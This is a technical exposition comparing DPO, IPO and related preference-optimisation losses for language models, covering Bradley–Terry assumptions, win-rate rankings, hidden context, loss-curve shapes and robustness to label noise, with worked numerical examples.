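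For the three rates of 0.9, the curl is 2.20 + 2.20 − 2.20 = 2.20. If three people rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. The curl of this cycle is 3 log 2, or 2.08, slightly less than in the first example, which has no cycle. A large triangle-curl therefore shows that the log-odds are not additive, but it does not show that preferences are circular.

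The main theorem bounds the excess loss in terms of the triangle-curl. The excess loss is the expected loss minus the lowest value that any predictor of preferences could reach, including predictors that don't use scores. With unrestricted scores, the smallest excess loss is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If all true and predicted rates lie between δ and 1 − δ, it is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. In the 0.9 example, with both answers in each pair drawn uniformly from the three, the triangle-curl is 1.07. The upper bound is then 0.045, and with δ = 0.03 the lower bound is 0.00016. The actual smallest excess loss is 0.016, about a hundred times the lower bound, so the lower bound is mainly useful for proving that the excess loss can't be zero when the triangle-curl is positive.

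For a trained network, Wills and colleagues add terms for limited capacity and for finite data. As the network grows, the capacity term shrinks, the data term can increase, and the triangle-curl term does not change. They leave estimating triangle-curl from comparison data to future work, so their results do not show how large this floor is for real preference data. The theory also assumes finite log-odds, so it does not cover unanimous preferences.

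A higher loss does not necessarily mean worse decisions. Wills and colleagues relate the two using their measure of contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons with a positive margin, with a margin of zero counting as half. This accuracy falls short of the best possible value by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the 0.9 example, the bound allows a shortfall of up to 0.18, but the true shortfall is zero because the compromise scores still put A above B and B above C. Accuracy depends only on the signs of the margins, so even perfect accuracy is little guide to the text the policy would produce.

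Some datasets satisfy the Bradley–Terry model by construction. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that this happens when, for a given prompt, the preferred answer comes from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected answer comes independently from another, p₋. This would be the case, for example, if a developer always labeled a strong model's answer as preferred and a weak model's answer as rejected. The score that fits such data is log( p₊(y) / p₋(y) ). Although the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, the score in this example measures only how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write the answer. It tracks quality only to the extent that the two models differ in quality and not in, say, length or formatting.

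### What the fitted scores rank

When no scores fit the preferences exactly, the loss usually still has a minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by average win rate, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count.

A short version of the proof goes as follows. Let s(a) be the score of answer a and p(a, c) the share of people who prefer a to c. At a finite minimum, the slope of the expected loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives

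Σ_c σ( s(a) − s(c) ) = Σ_c p(a, c)

with both sums over all answers c other than a. In words, the model predicts the right total win rate for each answer, even if it gets the individual pairs wrong. Now add ½ to both sides. On the left, this is the same as including c = a in the sum, since σ(0) = ½. The left side becomes F(s(a)), where

F(t) = Σ_c σ( t − s(c) )

with the sum now over all the answers. F is the same function whichever answer one started from, and it increases with t. Therefore s(a) is greater than s(b) exactly when F(s(a)) is greater than F(s(b)), which is exactly when a has the higher average win rate.

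The argument also works if both answers in each pair are drawn independently from one sampling distribution. Weighting each opponent c by its probability then shows that the scores rank answers by their average win rate against that distribution. In DPO, the scores are implicit rewards, so the ranking applies to the log-ratios between an unrestricted policy and the reference policy. The answer with the highest average win rate gets the largest proportional increase in probability, but it may not become the most likely answer if its probability under the reference policy was low.

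An option can have the highest average win rate even when a majority prefers another option to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A beats both of the others, but its average win rate is 0.60 and B's is 0.65, because B beats C by a wide margin. The fitted scores therefore rank B first. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO would produce B about 81% of the time and A about 19%. The contextual preference accuracy is 0.63, although 0.70 was possible.

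*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) reports the same failure in the Elo ratings of game players. In its example, player 1 beats players 2 and 3 at the same rate γ, and player 2 beats player 3 at rate δ. The win-rate rule ranks player 2 first whenever δ is above 3γ − 1. At γ = 0.55, δ only has to exceed 0.65. This can't happen when γ is two-thirds or more, because δ would have to exceed 1.

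The win-rate rule also casts doubt on an experiment in Azar and colleagues with four answers. Answer y₄ beats each of the others 75% of the time, while y₁ beats y₂ 99% of the time but loses to y₃ and y₄ 75% of the time. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, they report that DPO favours y₁ and IPO favours y₄, and attribute DPO's result to the 99% win. But the average win rate is 0.75 for y₄ and only 0.50 for y₁. If the pairs were equally common, the exact minimum of the expected DPO loss would favour y₄ by several thousand to one. Even the average log-odds are higher for y₄. The reported difference probably comes from how they sampled the comparisons or from the optimisation, and it is not evidence that the logistic loss itself favours y₁.

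The rule also shows that DPO matches the log-odds version of the Ψ objective only when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Suppose 40% of people prefer A to B, 99.9% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. The Ψ objective favours A because its average log-odds are higher, but DPO favours B because its average win rate is higher (0.75 against 0.70).

When the Bradley–Terry model can't fit people's preferences exactly, how often each pair appears in the data can change the ranking, including which answer comes first, even if the preferences stay the same. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to such preferences amounts to the same frequency-weighted projection that Gopalan and colleagues found for restricted policies, but here the weighting matters even when the scores are unrestricted. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B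 to C. If the dataset compares A with B and A with C but never B with C, the scores fit the data perfectly and rank A first, with B and C tied, although 90% of people would prefer B to C.

### Scores learned from people who disagree

The 4–1 split in favour of A could come from five people who all slightly prefer A but sometimes choose B by mistake, or from four people who always choose A and one who always chooses B. Both cases produce the same records and therefore the same fitted scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call what distinguishes such cases hidden context, meaning information that affects the labels but is not part of the model's input.

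One example is a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a minority need the information badly. Comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not how much it matters to them, so the majority's mild preference prevails even though mentioning the grants would have the greater average benefit.

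No way of processing the labels can fix this in general. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone, while answer B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. If B were instead worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, its average would be −1. People would choose B half the time in both cases, so even unlimited comparisons could not show whether B is better or worse than A on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues find that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores do rank answers by average value if each answer's value varies between people independently and with the same distribution.

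Pooling can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee, and fitted a single model to their combined choices. The model's output was lukewarm coffee. Average win rates help explain why. If half of all people rank the options iced, lukewarm, hot and the other half rank them in reverse, each option wins half its comparisons. Lukewarm coffee, everyone's second choice, gets the same score as iced and hot coffee, which half the people like best and half like least.

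Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the test with a small language model and two simulated raters, one favouring short sentences and one favouring long ones. They used a logistic loss without a reference policy and divided each log-probability by the sentence's length. The trained model often wrote medium-length sentences, which neither rater favoured. When the labels came from a single simulated rater who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. The experiment shows a mechanism, but the raters were artificial and their tastes were extreme, so it doesn't show how often the mechanism matters.

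Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effect in real labels from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. In half of the comparisons, people chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into a harmful reply. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%.

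These experiments used reward models, but the results should carry over to DPO, at least for an unrestricted policy and a loss with a finite minimum. Azar and colleagues prove that, under those conditions, DPO is equivalent to training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it, even if preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan and colleagues reduced the problem by training a separate reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, then judging answers by the low end of that range. This cut the rate at which the combined model favoured harmful answers to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. DPO has one implicit reward per answer, so a policy trained with it doesn't provide such a range.

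## The squared-error loss and its derivation from an expected objective

Azar and colleagues obtain IPO by setting Ψ(q) = q in their general objective. The policy should then maximise

win rate against μ − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where μ is the sampling distribution. The win rate is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer drawn from the policy to one drawn from μ. It always lies between 0 and 1, so a large enough β can hold the policy near the reference policy whatever people prefer.

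In the two-answer example, suppose everyone prefers A and both μ and the reference policy are uniform. A policy that always produces A beats B half the time and ties with A the other half. A tie counts as half a win, so its win rate is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log 2, or about 0.69, so at β = 1 its objective value is 0.06, while the reference policy's is 0.50. The optimal policy produces A with probability 0.62 and has an objective value of 0.53.

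### From the objective to a squared error

Write w(y) for the average win rate of a single answer y against opponents from μ. The policy's win rate is the average of w over its own answers, so w takes the place of the reward, and the optimal policy has the familiar form

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( w(y) / β ) / Z

One could train a model to estimate w and then run reinforcement learning on it. To get a single loss instead, Azar and colleagues remove Z as in the derivation of DPO, by comparing two answers. Let ℓ(y) be the log-ratio of answer y, and let h(y, y′) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) be the margin of any answer y over any other answer y′. At the optimum,

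h(y, y′) = ( w(y) − w(y′) ) / β

for every pair. The optimal policy solves all these equations at once. Squaring the error in each and averaging over pairs drawn from μ gives one expected loss:

L(π) = average of [ h(y, y′) − ( w(y) − w(y′) ) / β ]²

L is zero at π\* and can't be negative, so π\* is a minimum. It is also the only one. The policy's probabilities can be written as exp(s(y)) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all answers, where each s(y) can be any real number. The sum cancels in h, so h is linear in the s(y) and L is quadratic. The quadratic part of L is the average of (s(y) − s(y′))², which is never negative, so L is convex and every local minimum is global. This average is zero only if all the s(y) are equal. At a minimum, the only change that leaves L unchanged is therefore adding the same constant to every s(y), which doesn't affect the probabilities.

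The proof requires μ and the reference policy to give positive probability to the same answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that real datasets almost never constrain the policy this fully. The proof also requires that s(y) can be chosen freely for each answer. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that the IPO loss is still a linear regression when the s(y) are weighted sums of fixed features. In a neural network, the s(y) depend nonlinearly on the parameters, and the loss can have several minima.

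### From win rates to labels

Comparison records don't contain w. A record has one label for one pair, and estimating w(y) directly would take many comparisons involving the same answer. Azar and colleagues therefore replace the difference in win rates with the label I(y, y′), which is 1 if the person prefers y and 0 otherwise:

average of [ h(y, y′) − I(y, y′) / β ]²

Using labels in place of win rates can give the wrong target for a given ordered pair, but the errors cancel when both orders are included. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B and μ is uniform. Then w(A) is 0.65 and w(B) is 0.35, so h(A, B) should be 0.3/β and h(B, A) should be −0.3/β. The average labels for the two orders are 0.8 and 0.2, which give targets of 0.8/β and 0.2/β, both too high by 0.5/β. Because h(B, A) is minus h(A, B), these equal errors push the policy in opposite directions. At β = 1, with h short for h(A,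 B), the loss is ½h² − 0.3h + 0.045 with win rates and ½h² − 0.3h + 0.5 with labels. Both have their minimum at h = 0.3.

With more answers, the cancellation involves other pairs as well. In the earlier case, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. Averaged over both orders, the labels give target margins of 0.1/β for A over B, 0.1/β for A over C and 0.4/β for B over C. No policy has these margins, because the margin of A over C must be the sum of the other two. The least-squares fit gives margins of −0.033/β, 0.233/β and 0.267/β, respectively. These are the differences between the average win rates, which are 0.567 for A, 0.600 for B and 0.333 for C, divided by β.

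The general proof starts by expanding both squares. The h² terms are the same, and the squared targets don't depend on the policy. Only the cross terms remain, so it is enough to show that

average of h(y, y′) I(y, y′) = average of h(y, y′) ( w(y) − w(y′) )

On the left, we write h as ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′). For a fixed y, the average label over all opponents is w(y). For a fixed y′, it is 1 − w(y′), because I is 1 when y′ loses. The left side is therefore the average of ℓ(y)w(y) minus the average of ℓ(y′)(1 − w(y′)). Since y and y′ have the same distribution, we can rename y′ as y in the second average and combine the two into the average of ℓ(y)(2w(y) − 1).

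Multiplying out the right side gives four products. Two of them, ℓ(y)w(y) and ℓ(y′)w(y′), have the same average. The other two, ℓ(y)w(y′) and ℓ(y′)w(y), each have an average equal to the average of ℓ times the average of w, because y and y′ are drawn independently. The average of w is ½, since an answer beats another drawn from the same distribution half the time. The right side is therefore also the average of ℓ(y)(2w(y) − 1), which completes the proof.

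So the proof requires the two answers to be independent draws from one distribution. The film-review data of Rafailov and colleagues meet this condition because they use every pair among four independent continuations from the same model. Removing pairs of identical answers does no harm, because their margin is always zero and they therefore only add a constant to the loss, as Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) note in *Explicit Preference Optimization*.

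Other ways of selecting pairs change the result. Suppose a developer always compares an answer from one model, which writes only A, with an answer from another, which writes B or C equally often. With the preferences above, the target margin is 0.1/β for A over both B and C, and no other comparison conflicts with this. Minimizing the loss therefore puts A first and ties B and C. But the dataset's answers are half A and a quarter each B and C, and against that mixture A and B both have a win rate of 0.55, while C has 0.35. The fitted policy is therefore not the optimum of the win-rate objective for that mixture, and more labels of the same kind would not change this. Keeping only the best and worst of several answers also makes the two draws dependent, so the proof no longer applies.

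### The target

Datasets usually list the preferred answer first. Read in that order, every label is 1, although the expected loss needs both orders. Azar and colleagues count each record twice, as (y⁺, y⁻) with label 1 and as (y⁻, y⁺) with label 0. With h again the margin of the preferred answer, the average of the two terms is

½ [ (h − 1/β)² + h² ] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

The last term is a constant, so the IPO loss for one record is

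(h − 1/(2β))²

Using both orders also makes the estimate less noisy than picking one at random. Someone who forgot the second order would train towards 1/β and double every margin, which is equivalent to halving β. (The published version of the paper multiplies the loss by β, while Azar and colleagues left this factor out of their November 2023 preprint. It changes the size of the gradient but not the location of the minimum.)

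In the two-answer example with a uniform reference policy, the probability of A is σ(h). If all five labels favour A, each record's loss is smallest at h = 1/(2β). If only four do, the fifth record's loss is smallest at h = −1/(2β), and the margin that minimises the total loss is the average of the five values, 0.3/β.

| Labels | β | IPO margin | Probability of A, IPO | Probability of A, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
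| 4–1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 4–1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.999999 |
| 5–0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | tends to 1 |
| 5–0 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.993 | tends to 1 |

Changing one label out of five moves the IPO margin by 0.2/β, regardless of its starting value, so no single label can send the optimum to infinity. The margin can still be large, however. If a pair's only label comes from the 20% of people who prefer B, IPO gives A, the answer most people prefer, a probability of 0.38 at β = 1 but only 0.007 at β = 0.1.

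A loss of zero doesn't guarantee that the policy ranks the preferred answer higher. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) rewrites the IPO target as the reference policy's log-odds for the pair plus 1/(2β). If the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9, its log-odds are −2.20. A policy with zero loss reverses this ranking only if 1/(2β) is above 2.20, so β must be below about 0.23. At β = 1, the loss is zero when the preferred answer has a probability of 0.15.

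### The same β in two losses

In both methods, the optimal margin is a difference in reward divided by β, but DPO's rewards are in log-odds, which have no upper limit, while IPO's are win rates, which can differ by at most 1. With only two answers, the IPO difference is the preference rate minus ½ for any μ.

| Share preferring A | βh at the DPO optimum | βh at the IPO optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
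| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 | 9.4 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.50 | infinite |

When people are almost evenly split, DPO at β = 0.4 and IPO at β = 0.1 give nearly the same policy. The policies differ when preferences are stronger, and no single conversion factor between the two β values works for a whole dataset.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) contrasts DPO, which tries to match the true reward gap of each pair, with IPO, which has a uniform target of βh = ½. The uniform target strengthens the training signal for pairs with a smaller gap and weakens it for pairs with a larger one. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of ½ corresponds to a 62% preference. This description fits single records, but the policy doesn't end up with a uniform margin when labels disagree or pairs share answers, as the 4–1 split and the example with A, B and C show.

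With more than two answers, IPO's margins also depend on which other answers μ produces. Suppose A and B each make up 5% of the samples, and the rest are garbled texts that A and B almost always beat. If 80% of people prefer A to B, w(A) is about 0.965 and w(B) about 0.935. The optimal margin is then 0.03/β, a tenth of its value in the two-answer example, even though opinions about A and B haven't changed. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO's optimal margin stays at 1.39/β. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when there are a few good answers and many poor ones, sampling more of the better answers widens IPO's margins among the good ones and makes the policy less varied.

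The β values that developers choose in practice are further apart than the table suggests, and in the opposite direction. For a model based on Llama 3, Hu and colleagues reused the best settings from earlier tuning, β = 0.05 for DPO and β = 0.5 for IPO, with the same learning rate. This is probably because DPO runs stop long before their optimum. At β = 0.05, DPO would need a margin of 28 to match an 80% preference, while IPO's target at β = 0.5 is a margin of 1. Hu and colleagues also warn that the IPO target can be arbitrarily large when β is small, which makes the loss very steep at the start and can destabilise gradient descent.

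### Win rate as the objective

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that some form of win rate is the only evaluation that comparison data can support without further assumptions. They require a measure to increase with the probability that people prefer answer y to opponent y′ for a given prompt, and to be the corresponding weighted average for a mixture of prompts, policies or opponents. They prove that the only measures meeting both requirements are averages of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) for some strictly increasing Ψ.

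The result therefore supports the whole family of objectives, including the one with log-odds, and gives no reason to prefer the identity. A better argument for the identity is that a single 0-or-1 label is an unbiased estimate of the preference rate, whereas the label's log-odds are infinite. The plain win rate also requires no theory of how people choose. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), which uses the win rate to evaluate policies, points out that it can be estimated without the Bradley–Terry model as long as the data cover the relevant pairs.

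Zhang and Ranganath tested the choice of Ψ separately from the squared-error loss. They used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and two public preference datasets, which they relabelled with a judge model so that the preference probabilities were known. They ran PPO on the KL-penalised objective with the identity, the logarithm and the log-odds, at four values of β. No choice of Ψ was best throughout. On Anthropic's HH data with the judge's exact probabilities and β = 0.1, the identity won 68% of comparisons with the starting model and the log-odds won 50%. On the OpenAssistant data with a Bradley–Terry reward model and the same β, the identity won 54% and the log-odds won 67%. Results for a single Ψ also varied erratically with β, and the reduction in a run's training loss predicted its win rate better than Ψ did. This suggests that optimisation difficulties hid any effect Ψ has.

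The IPO loss averages errors over recorded answers, but the win rate depends on the answers the policy produces. Zhang and Ranganath show that losses of this kind can fall without the win rate rising, and they recommend choosing between saved versions of a model by measured win rate.

IPO doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, but it still scores each answer with a single number, w(y). For an unrestricted policy and independent draws from one distribution, DPO's fitted scores also rank answers by average win rate, provided its loss has a minimum. The two losses then agree on which answers gain most relative to the reference policy, but not on how much. In the example with A, B and C, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, IPO gives B 56%, A 40% and C 4%, while DPO gives B about 81% and A about 19%. Both favour B, although a majority prefers A to either alternative.

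This order depends on the opponents. A's win rate is above B's whenever C makes up less than a quarter of μ, since B's high average comes from beating C. Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution makes IPO rank such a majority favourite first for every set of preferences, but that for each set with a favourite, some distribution does. Their proof uses distributions that favour the better answers, which seems realistic for samples from a well-trained model. If preferences grow stronger along a ranking, so that people prefer first to third at least as often as first to second or second to third, IPO keeps the ranking under any sampling distribution. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property.

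Another way to choose the opponents is to sample them from the policy being trained. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) draws both answers from the current policy throughout training. It shows that the minimiser of this online version of IPO is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete on win rate, each with its own KL penalty. At the equilibrium, neither policy can gain by changing alone. In the A, B and C example at β = 0.1, the equilibrium gives A 63%, B 30% and C 7%, so the majority favourite comes first. However, the training target now changes with the policy, and Chen and colleagues prove that repeated retraining on the policy's own samples can oscillate when preferences are cyclic and the updates are large.

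If one answer has the highest average win rate, a policy maximises its own win rate by producing only that answer, and IPO approaches this policy as β shrinks. Hu and colleagues trained a policy on simulated preferences between three possible answers, with Bradley–Terry shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. With β = 0.00001, IPO and DPO both put essentially all the probability on the first answer.

### The experiments with three and four answers

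Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on policies that choose among three or four answers. In the three-answer runs, each of the 18,000 steps used nine records drawn at random. The researchers repeated each setting with 10 random seeds and found very little variation, which is unsurprising because the datasets contain two or three records and are the same for every seed.

On the records that rank *a* above *b* above *c*, DPO had ended up with a policy that chooses *a*, whereas IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when β was large. This matches the exact minimum of the IPO loss, where the margin is 1/(3β) between neighbours and 2/(3β) between *a* and *c*. At β = 1, the probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c* are therefore 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. At β = 0.1, the probability of *a* rises to 0.96.

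The experiment on an answer that never wins is harder to interpret, because both the preprint and the published version print a dataset that omits that answer, *c*. With the two printed records, in which *a* and *b* each beat the other once, neither IPO nor DPO would shift the policy, because IPO's targets for *a* over *b* are 1/(2β) and −1/(2β), and the best margin is zero. If a record in which *c* loses were added, IPO would give *c* a probability of 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.003 at β = 0.1.

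In the four-answer experiment, IPO chooses y₄, as the derivation predicts. With uniform sampling and ties counted as half, the printed preferences give average win rates of 0.50, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.69, so IPO at β = 0.1 should produce y₄ about 78% of the time. The exact DPO minimum also favours y₄.

Azar and colleagues did not train a language model and left doing so to future work. The policies in their experiments have a free parameter for each answer, and they had already proved that the minimum is unique in this setting. The experiments therefore illustrate the derivation, but they couldn't show whether the squared-error loss helps a network that shares its parameters across prompts.

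## How the shape of the loss curve matters

For a single record, DPO and IPO both start from βh and differ only in the curve that turns it into a loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) treats them as members of one family, in which the loss for a record is f(βh) and f can be any convex function with a downward slope at zero.

This family of losses comes from binary classification. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person picked, so any binary classification loss f can be applied to the difference between the two answers' scores. Replacing that difference with βh gives a loss for the policy. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy minimising this loss is the KL-penalised optimum for the reward model trained with the same f. One-stage and two-stage training therefore match for other losses as well as the logistic loss, as long as the policy is unrestricted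 and the loss has a minimum.

Because the loss slopes downward at a margin of zero, training begins by raising the margin. If a pair has mixed labels, the optimal margin favours the majority's choice. The curves differ in the size of that margin and in how strong the gradient is before the margin reaches it.

### Four curves

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βh), comes from support vector machines, a classification method. Tang and colleagues associate it with SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), a preference method from 2023. The exponential loss, exp(−βh), comes from the classification algorithm AdaBoost, and Tang and colleagues knew of no preference method that used it. The squared error, (βh − ½)², is the IPO loss multiplied by β². The table gives the value of each loss, with its slope in brackets. A negative slope means training raises the margin.

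| βh | Logistic | Hinge | Squared | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 (−0.88) | 3 (−1) | 6.25 (−5) | 7.39 (−7.39) |
| 0 | 0.69 (−0.50) | 1 (−1) | 0.25 (−1) | 1 (−1) |
| 0.5 | 0.47 (−0.38) | 0.5 (−1) | 0 (0) | 0.61 (−0.61) |
| 1 | 0.31 (−0.27) | 0 (from −1 to 0) | 0.25 (+1) | 0.37 (−0.37) |
| 3 | 0.05 (−0.05) | 0 (0) | 6.25 (+5) | 0.05 (−0.05) |

The logistic and exponential losses always push the margin βh up, but more weakly as it grows. The hinge loss pushes it up with constant strength until βh reaches 1, then stops. The squared error pushes the margin back down once it exceeds ½. At βh = 3, it pushes down as strongly as it pushes up at βh = −2, even though the policy already fits the label at βh = 3.

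A wrong label on an easy pair produces a large negative βh, because the policy has learned from other records to rank the pair the other way. The logistic and hinge slopes never exceed 1 in size, which limits the influence of any one mislabeled record. The squared error's slope has no limit, so it is the most sensitive to outliers of the three losses in common use. The exponential loss is even more sensitive when βh is below about −1.26. At βh = −5, its slope is −148, compared with −11 for the squared error.

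For a pair with mixed labels, the best margin balances the pushes from both sides. With two answers, the expected losses have these minima:

| Share preferring A | Logistic | Hinge | Squared | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | βh = 0.41 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1 | 0.49 | 2.30 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 or more | 0.50 | infinite |

The optimal margin under the hinge loss depends only on which answer has the majority. In a 3–2 split, changing one label moves that margin from 1/β to −1/β, ten times as far as the same change moves the IPO margin. So a loss can have a finite target and still be unstable when opinion is nearly even. The exponential optimum is half the log-odds, so the exponential loss at β and DPO at 2β have the same optimum here, although they react very differently to outliers.

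Tang and colleagues repeated Azar and colleagues' experiment, in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *a* beats *c*. At β = 1, the logistic and exponential losses again led to a policy that always chooses *a*, while the hinge and squared losses did not. Under the hinge loss, training from a uniform policy stops once the margins between *a* and *b* and between *b* and *c* reach 1, which gives *a* a probability of about 0.67. Tang and colleagues add that losses whose gradient approaches zero without reaching it as the margin grows are reasonably well behaved when preferences are not unanimous.

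### The pull toward the reference policy

None of these losses contains a KL term, so any restraint has to come from the curve itself. Tang and colleagues explain it by approximating the loss near the reference policy, where every h is close to zero:

average f(βh) ≈ f(0) − |f′(0)| β × (average h) + ½ f″(0) β² × (average h²)

The middle term rewards larger margins for the preferred answers. The last term penalises margins of either sign and is smallest when the policy matches the reference policy on the recorded pairs. Every smooth loss in the family therefore resembles a squared error at first, and the ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| sets the strength of the penalty relative to the reward. This ratio is ½ for the logistic loss and 2 for (βh − ½)², so DPO starts out like IPO with a β one quarter as large. This is why the two methods nearly agree at those settings when people are almost evenly split between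 the answers.

The approximation is accurate for weak preferences but gets worse as preferences become stronger. For the logistic loss, it gives an optimal βh of 0.20 when 55% prefer A, which is correct to two decimals. At 80% it gives 1.2 instead of 1.39, and at 100% it gives 2 instead of infinity. It also cannot describe the hinge loss, which is linear around zero and limits the policy only because it becomes flat at βh = 1.

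The penalty on h² is an average over recorded pairs, whereas a KL penalty is an average over answers that the policy produces. In the earlier example where C is never compared with A or B, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 has h = 0 on every record. Its h² penalty is therefore zero, but its KL divergence from the uniform reference policy is 0.70.

If the pairs came from the current policy, the two penalties would push in the same direction. The gradient of KL(π, π_ref) equals the gradient of ¼h² averaged over independent pairs from π, with the sampled pairs held fixed. (Tang and colleagues give ½ because their derivation drops a factor of 2.) Recorded pairs stay the same while the policy changes, so the penalties align less as training proceeds. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) similarly points out that DPO enforces its KL constraint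 only at the optimum, not during training.

Recording every kind of answer does not fully solve the problem. Tang and colleagues construct an example in which the reference policy and the sampling distribution each have three peaks, and the policy is a shifted copy of the reference policy. Both penalties are smallest at a shift of zero, but the penalty on h² has other local minima, some far from zero. Gradient descent could settle in one without reducing the KL divergence.

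In a test on text summaries, with a 700-million-parameter model and the squared error, the KL divergence and the average of ½h² moved together when β was large but not when β was small. Where they moved together, the KL divergence rose from about 0.3 to 30 and the average of ½h² from about 0.03 to 3. Both grew about a hundredfold, so Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the KL divergence varies far more drastically holds only in absolute terms.

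Tang and colleagues also measured how far the policies moved under each loss. At large β, the squared error kept them closest to the reference policy, the hinge loss came next, and the logistic and exponential losses allowed the most movement. The behaviour at large margins, where the squared error turns upward and the exponential loss flattens, explains this order better than the ratio at zero. That ratio is 1 for both losses, because they write the squared error as (βh − 1)².

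They conclude that DPO needs a larger β than IPO to keep the model equally close to the reference model. When an 11-billion-parameter preference model supplied the labels and judged the results, the squared error did best with β near 1 and most other losses with β near 10. When they trained on human labels and used the language model PaLM 2 as the judge, almost every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1. Hu and colleagues' tuned values were larger for IPO than for DPO, so the shape of the curve is a poor guide to the β that works best in short training runs.

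### Wrong labels

*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the share of noisy preferences at 20% to 40% for both human and AI annotators. These include ambiguous choices as well as incorrect ones, so a loss that corrects errors will also treat real disagreement as error.

Label smoothing is the simplest response. It treats each label as wrong with probability ε and mixes the two possible losses accordingly:

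(1 − ε) × [−log σ(βh)] + ε × [−log σ(−βh)]

The slope with respect to βh is ε − σ(−βh). It is zero at

βh = log( (1 − ε) / ε )

so the logistic loss now has a finite target even when all labels agree. At ε = 0.1 the target is log 9, about 2.2. Beyond it the slope turns positive but never exceeds ε, so the pull back is much gentler than the squared error's.

A finite target can still be very large. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, smoothing's target of βh = 2.2 makes A about 3.5 billion times as likely as B, whereas IPO's target makes it about 150 times as likely. Smoothing also weakens the learned preference when the labels for a pair already differ. If four of five labels favor A and β = 1, smoothing lowers the optimal probability of A from 0.80 to 0.74.

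Smoothing makes the policy more cautious, but it does not undo the errors. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that does so on average. They assume that annotators' true choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that each label then flips independently with a known probability ε below ½. Let L be the DPO loss for a record as it stands and L′ the loss with the two answers swapped. The corrected loss is

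[ (1 − ε) L − ε L′ ] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why it works, let L be the loss under the true label and L′ the loss under the flipped label. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the numerator is (1 − ε)L − εL′. With probability ε it is wrong and the numerator is (1 − ε)L′ − εL. When we average the two cases by probability, the L′ terms cancel and the coefficient of L is (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L, the loss on clean data.

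Smoothing and correction have opposite effects on the gradient. DPO gives each record a weight of σ(−βh). Smoothing subtracts ε from this weight, and the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4. The added term stays constant as the margin grows, so only records with the opposite preference can balance it. It is similar to the constant push in the "unlikelihood" baseline, which Rafailov and colleagues found to produce meaningless text.

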